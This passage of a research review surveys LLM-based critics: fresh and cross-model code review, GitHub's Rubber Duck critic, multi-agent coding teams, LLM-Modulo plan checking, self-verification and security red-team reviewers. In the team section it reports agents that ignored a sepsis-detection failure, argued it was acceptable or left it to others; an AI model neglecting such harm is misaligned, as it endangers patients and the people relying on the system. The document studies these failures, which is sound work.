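The fresh conversation clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old one could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported that lead over a single review as significant. Song later found that in one run of the same-conversation reviews, 92% of the reported errors appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output, so Song excluded the run, and the lead was no longer significant.

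Another flaw in the comparison is that the model reviewed the Korean artefacts in Korean in the old conversation but in English in the fresh one. It isn't clear which conversation this favours, because the model may work better in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

Even so, a fresh reviewer has little to read. Song estimates about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working conversation. The better reason to use a fresh review is probably that repeating a review in the old conversation seems to add more noise than information.

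### A different model

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same 30 artefacts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4's score did not differ significantly from Claude's in a fresh conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

The two strong reviewers found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41.2%, compared with an overlap of 52.2% between separate sessions of the same model. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

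In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed their own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked whether the final program was correct.

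| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

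Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts produced the largest gain in the table, repairing 26 of the 33 wrong ones. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts produced the only loss, breaking 13 of the 106 correct ones. This pattern fits a simple explanation, that review helps when the reviewer is at least as good at the task as the writer. If a different perspective mattered most, both pairings should have helped.

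GPT-5.5 also solved 15 more problems when it reviewed its own drafts, compared with 21 more when Claude reviewed them. Self-review therefore provided about 71% of the improvement without a second model (calculated from the published counts). Claude writing alone solved slightly more problems than the best pair, at about half the cost.

Xiang and colleagues let the reviewer rewrite the program, so their results don't separate skill at finding faults from skill at fixing them. If the reviewer had only sent comments to a generator that could run its code, the generator might have rejected some of GPT-5.5's thirteen harmful changes.

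Farrag also found large differences within a model family. In two pairs of models from the same developer, the stronger model rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain and propose a fix. The stronger model rejected 3.8% and the weaker one 18.6% in one pair, and the rates were 9.4% and 18.4% in the other. Choosing a stronger model from the same family can therefore matter as much as changing family.

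### GitHub's Rubber Duck

The best-known product built on review by a different model is Rubber Duck, a critic inside GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. GitHub introduced it as an experiment in which GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. In May 2026, GitHub upgraded that critic to GPT-5.5 and added a Claude critic for sessions that run on GPT models. Rubber Duck became generally available in June 2026.

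The main agent decides when to ask for a critique. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* lists the usual moments:

- after the agent has planned a substantial change and before it writes any code, which GitHub considers the most valuable time because a change of course is still cheap
- partway through a complex piece of work
- after it has written tests, to check that they cover what the user asked for
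- after repeated failures or unexpected results, in place of another attempt at the same approach

The agent usually skips the critic for small, familiar changes, but users can request a critique at any time. The software automatically picks a critic model that contrasts with the one running the session, and picks again if the user switches models.

Rubber Duck can read the whole code base but can't edit files or run commands that change anything. For each problem it reports the issue, its effect and a specific fix, and it sorts its findings into three classes. A *blocking issue* would make the work fail if left unfixed. A *non-blocking issue* lowers the quality without preventing success, and a *suggestion* is less urgent but would still noticeably improve the result. GitHub has configured the critic to ignore style, formatting, naming, grammar in comments and minor restructuring, and to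 say so plainly if it finds nothing. Like the reviewer in ExecuGraph, it has no veto, so the main agent decides what to act on and shows the user a summary.

GitHub tested the pairing on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large, difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. On the hardest problems, which GitHub identified over three trials, it scored 4.8% higher.

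It caught some faults that a narrow review of changed lines would easily miss. In one project, a new scheduler would have started and exited at once without running any jobs. In another case, a loop overwrote the same dictionary key on every pass, which silently dropped three of the four categories from every search. In a third, the new code stopped writing a database key that three other files still read.

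GitHub's announcement gives no pass rates, so it is hard to tell how large an improvement closing 74.7% of the gap is. It would be about 3 points if the gap were 4 points, and about 9 if the gap were 12. It is also unclear whether the 3.8% and 4.8% are percentage points or relative increases.

The larger problem is that adding the critic gave Sonnet a second look at its work, a reviewer with a fresh view, a reviewer from another model family, and extra computation, all at once. GitHub didn't report results with Opus or a second Sonnet as the critic, or with Sonnet spending the same extra computation on new attempts. GitHub's explanation, that models from different families have different blind spots, is plausible and agrees with the partial overlap Song measured. But a critic from the same family might have produced much of the same gain, as GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts did in Xiang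 and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used short contest problems, so it can't show how much of Rubber Duck's gain on large projects comes from using a critic from another family.

### Agents that review each other

Several agents can also criticise one another's work. Huang and colleagues tested an early version, *multi-agent debate*, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answered a mathematics problem, read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. This took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Taking the most common of nine independent answers from the same model was more accurate than debate, at 88.2%.

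*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

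A single agent mostly chose safer compromises than the team. The team scored about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, though the gap was small with the two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues then added review in three forms: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. No coder could finish a part until the reviewer approved it. They tried each form with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably brought the team up to the single agent's level.

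The transcripts suggest why. The manager had divided the program into eight parts, and agents tended to stay within their own. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, and to fix the problem once they noticed. Some agents ignored it, argued that it was acceptable or left it to others. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

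Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. When the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This analysis left out the teams with reviewers, so it offers only indirect evidence of why mutual review failed. It also relies on behaviour that the researchers observed but did not control.

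A comparison between two sets of instructions gives more direct evidence. In one version, each of the eight coders was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and could fix a problem in any part of it. This did not close the gap. In another, the manager gave that job to one coder, who could not assume that somebody else was doing it, and the average safety score rose by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the score rose by 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable of those tested.

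The result was weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Adding a safety lead alone gained only 1.5 points, and adding both the lead and the specification gained 8.5, compared with a single agent's 12.4-point advantage. Both tasks measure how a team balances two conflicting goals rather than whether its code is correct. A reviewer looking for an ordinary bug doesn't have to balance conflicting goals, so mutual review may work better for finding bugs than it did for these teams.

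## How are plans criticised before they are carried out?

Critics such as GitHub's Rubber Duck often review a plan before the agent writes any code, so there is nothing to run yet to see whether the plan fails. The critic has to work out what each step would do, which it can do reliably only if the task states what each step requires and changes.

### What makes a plan checkable

Researchers in automated planning usually describe problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the possible facts and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can be taken, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Another file gives the objects, the starting state and the *goal*. In an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a truck has to deliver a package from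 Paris to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it, and the truck can drive only between connected cities.

Let $s_0$ be the set of facts that are true at the start, $s_i$ the set after action $a_i$, and $G$ the goal. To check a plan of $n$ actions, a program tests the preconditions of each action, updates the state by deleting and adding facts, and finally looks for the goal:

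$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i=\bigl(s_{i-1}\setminus\mathrm{del}(a_i)\bigr)\cup\mathrm{add}(a_i), \qquad G\subseteq s_n$$

The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) first confirms that it can parse each action, then works this way. Most of the planning experiments below use VAL, a standard program for the same job, as their verifier.

*Blocksworld*, the usual test problem, has a single robot hand that stacks blocks. Suppose block B sits on block A and the goal is to put A on B. A model proposes to lift B off A, pick up A and put A on B. The checker stops at the second action, because picking up a block requires an empty hand and the hand still holds B. It can report the failed action and the unmet precondition. Putting B on the table before picking up A fixes the plan.

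A coding agent's plan rarely has this structure. It might propose to move the session code into a new module, update the callers and run the tests. A program can check that the files exist, but not that the three steps are enough. That would require a complete account of each edit's effects on the code base and of what the user wants, and nobody has either. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares such outlines to "wedding plans". They contain useful general knowledge, but readers can easily mistake them for plans that would work if followed literally.

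One way round this is to have a model translate the prose into a formal description and check that, but the translation can be wrong. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most of what models write in the planning language PDDL is grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to turn written plans into state machines for a model checker, and some passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that check a model's reasoning with the proof language Lean, since a model wrote the statements whose proofs Lean checks.

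### The LLM-Modulo loop

The best-known design for criticising plans is *LLM-Modulo*, which Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University set out in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). The name comes from a family of logic solvers that hand part of a problem to specialised checkers. The language model proposes plans, and a bank of separate critics tests them. In the version that Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built for *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, the loop runs as follows:

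1. A prompt generator combines the problem with background information, formatting instructions and worked examples.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
3. A format critic checks that the other programs can read the plan.
4. If they can, each remaining critic tests the plan against its own constraint, such as a spending limit.
5. If any critic objects, a *metacontroller* combines the messages into a new prompt, along with the original problem and the rejected plan.
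6. The loop ends when all the critics approve or the budget runs out, which in this study meant ten iterations.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish *hard* critics, which test correctness, from *soft* critics, which judge matters such as style or the user's preferences. A language model can act as a soft critic, but in their view never as a hard one. Only hard critics have to approve a plan before the loop returns it. A critic can reject a plan without explanation, name one fault, list every fault or suggest a better partial plan.

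People help set up the loop but don't take part in the rounds. An expert checks the description of the actions once for each domain, and a user can fill in missing details once for each problem. Kambhampati objects to having a person prompt the model repeatedly, because a person who knows the answer may steer the model to it without meaning to. This is the *Clever Hans* effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

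### What the critics can guarantee

A critic is *sound* if it never approves a plan that breaks its constraint. If every hard critic is sound and the loop returns only plans that all of them approve, every returned plan meets every constraint they check, however bad the model is.

Like any formal checker, VAL checks a plan only against what somebody has specified, so it will approve a plan that uses a closed road if the PDDL file still lists that road. A sound critic can still reject good plans.

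Nor does soundness ensure that the loop finds a plan. A planning system is *complete* if it finds a valid plan whenever one exists, and here that depends on what the model can propose. If each attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of being valid, the chance of success within $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports success rates far below what this formula predicts. GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 Blocksworld problems at the first attempt, so the formula predicts more than 99.9% within 15 attempts. With VAL choosing among 15 fresh attempts, it solved 68%. On *Mystery Blocksworld*, which has the same puzzles with misleading names for the actions and facts, it went from 4% to 9%, where the formula predicts 46% (both predictions are calculated from the published rates). Some problems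 were probably almost impossible for GPT-4, so further attempts at them helped little.

The loop also provides no way to distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one, since the budget runs out in both cases. The generator might identify an impossible goal, but early reasoning models were poor at this. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld problems with unreachable goals. The model identified 27% as unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19% and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. With randomised names, it also wrongly labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

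### Travel plans and timetables

A program can check many of the constraints in travel planning, although the task is less neatly defined than stacking blocks. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with a $1,400 budget. The prompt included the available flights, restaurants and rooms, so the model didn't have to search for them.

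The hard constraints covered the user's budget, room type, cuisine and transport. The "commonsense" constraints required complete information, a valid itinerary, and a variety of restaurants and attractions. A plan passed only if it met all of both kinds of constraint. In one example from the later study, the critics found that a room required a longer stay than the trip allowed and that a breakfast on the third day didn't appear in the data.

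With a limit of ten iterations, the loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 requests to 37. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 0% to 5%. It scored 0% when asked to reason step by step or when used with Reflexion, and only 0.6% with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions.

All the critics were needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 2.8% with only the commonsense critics, 1.6% with only the hard ones and 1.1% with only the format checks. These were 2024 models, and even the better one failed to produce a passing plan for 143 of the 180 requests, all of which people can solve.

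The critics applied the same constraints that the benchmark uses for scoring. This is reasonable when a user's constraints are known in advance, but it favours the loop in the comparison. The loop had up to ten attempts with the critics' feedback, while the baseline had a single attempt without it. Gundawar and colleagues didn't test ten fresh attempts with the same critics choosing among them, so the result doesn't show how much the feedback itself helped.

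The later study by the same group added newer models and three tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark of scheduling problems written in ordinary language. In *trip planning*, the model must find a route through several cities with direct flights and fixed dates. In *meeting planning*, it must arrange to see as many friends as possible in a day, and in *calendar scheduling*, it must find a time when everyone is free.

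| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Every score rose, but the loop helped much less on the hardest problems in some tasks. On trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct plans out of 200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15. In meeting planning, the only critic apart from the format check tested whether each meeting was possible. Even if it was sound for that constraint, it would pass a timetable that left out a friend it could have included, and that plan would fail the task.

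Gundawar and colleagues also varied the loop, mostly with GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling. Telling the model only that its plan was wrong worked consistently worse than listing the faults, but naming just the first fault worked about as well as naming them all. Asking for several plans at each step raised accuracy after ten iterations from 61.6% to 87.4%, but required many more proposals. On TravelPlanner, deleting options that the critics had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%. A critic's finding can evidently help more when the program uses it to narrow the choices than when the model only reads it.

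Early reasoning models gained even more from the loop. With outside critics and up to ten iterations, Valmeekam and colleagues raised o1-preview from 10% to 65% on TravelPlanner and from about 24% to 98% on Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. The cost rose from $68 to $432 for TravelPlanner and from $52 to $139 for the Blocksworld problems. A weaker model in a loop can solve more problems for less money than a stronger model alone. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini with 50 iterations solved 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

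### The case against self-verification

The loop would need no outside critics if a model could check its own plans. Many researchers expected models to be able to do this because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues reject the inference because the difference in difficulty applies only to algorithms that actually solve or check the problem. In their view, a language model does neither and instead approximately reconstructs text it has seen, so an easier problem need not lead to a better answer. They add that there is no reason to expect a model to write relevant criticism unless its training included corrections as well as correct examples. They argue that earlier reports of success either used tasks such as essay writing, which have no formal standard of correctness, or relied on a simulator to do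 the checking.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 alone solved 40. It solved 55 when it also criticised its own plans, for up to 15 iterations, and 88 when the plan validator VAL criticised them instead. The self-critique loop ended with 45 wrong plans, 38 of which GPT-4 had approved.

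That 84% false acceptance rate overstates how poor a verifier GPT-4 was. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the final plans included every wrong plan it approved but left out most of the wrong plans it rejected. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, it accepted 18.6% of the wrong ones. The errors in the loop still matter to a user, because 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved were invalid.

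Stechly and colleagues extended the test to Mystery Blocksworld and two other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no connected pair matches. Each task had 100 problems. The table shows the share of problems solved, followed by GPT-4's error rates as a verifier.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Outside verifier names first error | Outside verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
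|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |

Self-critique lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld. On Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, so the loop discarded correct answers and had moved on to worse ones by the time it timed out. GPT-4 often got preconditions wrong when it criticised plans, and it invented connections in the graphs.

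Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from many guesses and a sound verifier, and little from the content of the criticism. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where fresh attempts did slightly better than feedback. It fits poorly with Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error in its plan, compared with 68% with 15 fresh attempts and 72% with 25. Detailed criticism seems to have helped when GPT-4 could handle the problem well enough to use it.

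### Self-critique that works through every step

Despite the objection about easier checking, a model might still be able to check a PDDL plan, because checking means repeating a short procedure that the model can write out step by step. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with models from October 2024. The critique prompt contained the definition of every action. For each step of the plan, the model had to find the preconditions, check them against the current state and write down the resulting state.

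Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, using eight worked examples of criticism and a majority vote among five critiques. It reached 85.5% with a single critique and 91.5% with VAL in place of self-critique. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, both with single critiques and no worked examples. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

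Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt in turn, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. About 56% of Gemini's first plans were right in each run.

| Critique prompt | Correct after up to ten revisions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Action definitions and three-step instructions | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the action definitions | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-step instructions | 64.0% | 4,100 |
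| Only a general request to reason about the plan | 57.5% | 3,400 |

Self-critique was almost useless with the weakest prompt. Each plan took one call and each critique another, so 3,400 calls work out to about 1.7 plans per problem, compared with about 3.1 for the full prompt (calculated from the published totals). The critic with the weakest prompt stopped sooner because it approved wrong plans. The difference in prompts may explain part of the conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4 received a description of the domain but could criticise in any form. The models also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole conflict.

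Even with the best prompt, the most common error was still accepting a flawed plan, while rejecting a correct one was rare. Self-critique scored 93.2% on simple delivery problems, close to the 95.0% reached with VAL. The gap was wider on a hard version of a task where a robot collects keys and moves between rooms, at 43.5% against 52.3%. Gemini reached 37.8% on the group's version of Mystery Blocksworld. An outside checker did no better there, so the difficulty lay in finding plans rather than judging them.

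### How far the original claim still holds

Results from newer models largely refute the claim that language models cannot judge plans at all. Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether written plans from a standard planning benchmark were valid, and it was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan for a formal checker, the translation introduced more errors than the checker removed. Accuracy fell to 95.9%, not counting the 6.9% of cases in which the checker couldn't give a verdict.

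GPT-5 judged plans from the benchmark rather than its own, and models tend to be more lenient towards work they have just written. The test was also a single yes-or-no judgement, with no revision. It therefore shows that a model can verify plans accurately for this kind of problem, but not how well GPT-5 would criticise its own plans in a revision loop.

Recent results also count against the related claim that language models cannot plan. In a 2026 revision of their study, Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with the validator VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, given 30 minutes per task, solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random characters, so it probably didn't reach that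 score by retrieving familiar text, although it recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure.

A formal pipeline now helps some models far more than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of planning problems, both alone and within a system of agents built around PDDL. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three sets and more than 90% in the fourth, much better than GPT-5.4 alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

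Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks without a valid plan. Even an accurate model can approve a faulty plan, which VAL cannot do if the PDDL is correct. VAL also needs little compute, so there is not much reason to replace it with a model where a formal description already exists. Such problems may not need a language model at all. In the 2024 tests, the conventional planner Fast Downward solved all the standard Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and averaged 40 seconds.

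None of these experiments tested a coding agent's prose plan, which has no formal goal or complete list of effects. Step-by-step checking worked for Gemini partly because the prompt defined every action, but an agent about to change a large code base has no such definitions. For cases like this, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using several partial critics, as NASA does in mission planning, where each reviewer can say only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

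## What does a red-team reviewer add to an ordinary code review?

A red-team reviewer is a partial critic that looks for behavior the code allows beyond what the user wanted. An ordinary reviewer checks whether the code does what the user wanted.

Passing tests is weak evidence that code can withstand an attack, because most tests cover intended use. The `/safedir` function that CriticGPT criticised would pass a test with a file inside the folder and another with a file in an unrelated folder. An ordinary user has little reason to try the similarly named folder that defeats it.

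Two benchmarks test programs for both function and security. CWEval has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, each with security tests for a particular weakness. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which the model writes the server side of a web application, which is then tested with attacks written by experts. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran several models on both benchmarks in *MACGEN*. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote working programs for 80.7% of the CWEval tasks, but programs that were both working and secure for only 50.4%. On BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote working programs for 58.2% of the tasks and programs that were also secure for 42.4%. More than a third of GPT-4o's working programs and about a quarter of Sonnet's were insecure (calculated from the published rates).

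### Reading the code or demonstrating the fault

Some red-team reviewers read the code and compare it with a list of known weaknesses, usually the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of more than 900 types. Reading takes little effort and can reveal faults that would rarely appear when the code runs, but the reviewer may report a weakness that no attacker could use.

Other reviewers have to demonstrate the fault in an isolated copy of the program, called a *sandbox*. A successful demonstration proves that the fault exists, at least in that copy, but a failed one proves much less because the reviewer may have tried the wrong thing.

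*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using red-team data to guide a reviewer. GPT-4o wrote a library of paired insecure and secure programs. When a new program arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and a model summarises them as short rules for the reviewer. If the reviewer reports a weakness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a test for it and the system runs the test in a sandbox. The reviewer gives its final verdict after seeing the result.

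The test set contained 140 vulnerable programs and 140 repaired ones, with different types of weakness from those in the library.

| Reviewer | Method | Vulnerable programs found | Secure programs wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 121 | 116 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Rules only | 129 | 120 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Sandbox tests only | 112 | 97 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Rules and sandbox tests | 128 | 109 | 0.68 |
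| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain prompt | 116 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rules only | 123 | 62 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sandbox tests only | 111 | 42 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rules and sandbox tests | 119 | 50 | 0.77 |

The rules helped both models find more vulnerable programs but also made them flag more secure ones. The sandbox tests reduced both numbers. The combined gain was small, and a reviewer that flagged all 280 programs would have an F1 score of 0.67 (calculated from the counts), almost the same as GPT-4o with the full system. The number of false alarms probably stayed high because the model weighs a failed demonstration against its own reading of the code and can still reject the program.

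Claude did slightly better when it saw the three example programs instead of the rules, with 44 false alarms and an F1 score of 0.78. Guo and colleagues report a larger average gain of 14.7% for GPT-4o, but that figure includes three tasks in which the system screens text requests for bias, malice or hidden instructions, and the system did far better on those tasks than on code.

### MACGen and the loops before it

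Two systems from 2024 put security critics into a revision loop. One of them, *INDICT* (2024), used one critic for safety and another for helpfulness. In one example, the safety critic supplied information about a stronger hashing method, and the generator used it instead of a weak one.

In *AutoSafeCoder* (2024), one GPT-4o agent checked the code for weaknesses for up to four rounds. Another agent used *fuzzing*, running the code on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it failed. The system reduced vulnerabilities by 13%, and the first agent's feedback led to a successful correction in 53% of cases. Functionality fell by 3%, and no agent tested whether the revised code still worked as intended.

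INDICT's critics could read each other's comments, and Yu and colleagues argue that this blurred their roles. In their example, the critic responsible for function saw the security critic's feedback, started giving security advice too, and missed an ordinary logic error. In MACGen, each agent therefore receives only the finished output of earlier stages, without the reasoning behind it. The loop runs as follows:

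1. A planner writes a functional plan, and the generator writes a draft from it.
2. A security advisor inspects the task and the draft. If it sees no security risk, it skips the remaining analysis. Otherwise it identifies the likely weaknesses, looks up official coding standards and writes guidelines for this particular program. It also checks that the guidelines don't conflict with the program's purpose.
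3. The generator writes a new version that follows both the plan and the guidelines.
4. A reviewer checks the function and the security guidelines separately and sends its comments to the generator for revision.
5. The loop ends when the reviewer approves the program on both counts, or after two rounds of revision.

MACGen's reviewer only reads. Apart from a syntax checker, the loop has no outside tool to test the program, and no agent attacks it.

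Across six models on CWEval, MACGen raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 19.6 percentage points over a plain prompt. The table gives the GPT-4o results, including versions of MACGen with some agents removed. SecGuide, CodeGuarder and RESCUE are other methods that retrieve security advice or examples for the generator. The "secure" column counts only programs that compile.

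| Method | Working | Secure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80.7% | 53.9% | 50.4% |
| SecGuide | 33.6% | 53.7% | 29.4% |
| CodeGuarder | 71.4% | 65.5% | 54.6% |
| INDICT | 62.2% | 75.4% | 56.3% |
| RESCUE | 78.2% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| MACGen's reviewer only | 80.7% | 71.2% | 62.2% |
| MACGen's security advisor only | 74.0% | 77.1% | 66.4% |
| MACGen without the reviewer | 79.0% | 77.6% | 68.1% |
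| Complete MACGen | 79.8% | 79.3% | 70.6% |

Adding the reviewer alone made 14 more of the 119 programs both working and secure, without reducing the number that worked. With the planner and the security advisor already in place, adding the reviewer gained only three more (both figures are calculated from the published rates). Most of the benefit of a security review seems to be available before the generator writes its final version. The gain of 14 also overstates the value of the security check, because the same reviewer looks for functional errors.

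The advisor found the most security problems, but the code lost some function when the advisor worked alone. Adding the planner restored most of that function. The advisor's guidelines also needed to be specific to the draft. When Yu and colleagues removed the step in which the advisor reads the draft, GPT-4o's combined score fell from 70.6% to 56.3%.

MACGen had the best combined score with all six models, but its lead over RESCUE with GPT-4o is fragile. In a separate run with more randomness in the model's output, RESCUE averaged 69.2% on a single attempt and MACGen 67.0%.

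Newer models appear only in the BaxBench results:

| Model | Plain prompt, working | Plain prompt, working and secure | INDICT, working and secure | MACGen, working | MACGen, working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 21.2% | 30.4% | 49.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 10.8% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% | 35.7% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.2% | 42.4% | 59.7% | 79.3% | 61.2% |

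Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost 19 points with MACGen, mainly because more of its applications worked. The share of its working applications that were also secure rose only from 73% to 77%, while GPT-4o's rose from 46% to 63% (calculated from the table). So for a strong model, MACGen helped more with programming in general than with security.

INDICT came within 1.5 points of MACGen on Sonnet, so separating the agents may matter little for accuracy with models like it. Separation had the largest effect on the weakest GPT model, GPT-4o-mini, whose combined CWEval score dropped from 66.4% to 46.2% when Yu and colleagues let the agents share their full context. GPT-4o's score fell by less than two points. On 25 Python tasks with GPT-4o, MACGen cost $0.91 and averaged 28 seconds per task, while INDICT cost $4.68 and averaged 213 seconds.

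Some of MACGen's remaining failures show the limits of reviewing code by reading it. For instance, the reviewer could detect that a program checked digital signatures, but not that the check was too loose. Other failures depended on how a particular cryptographic library behaves at runtime.

### RvB and the attacker's report

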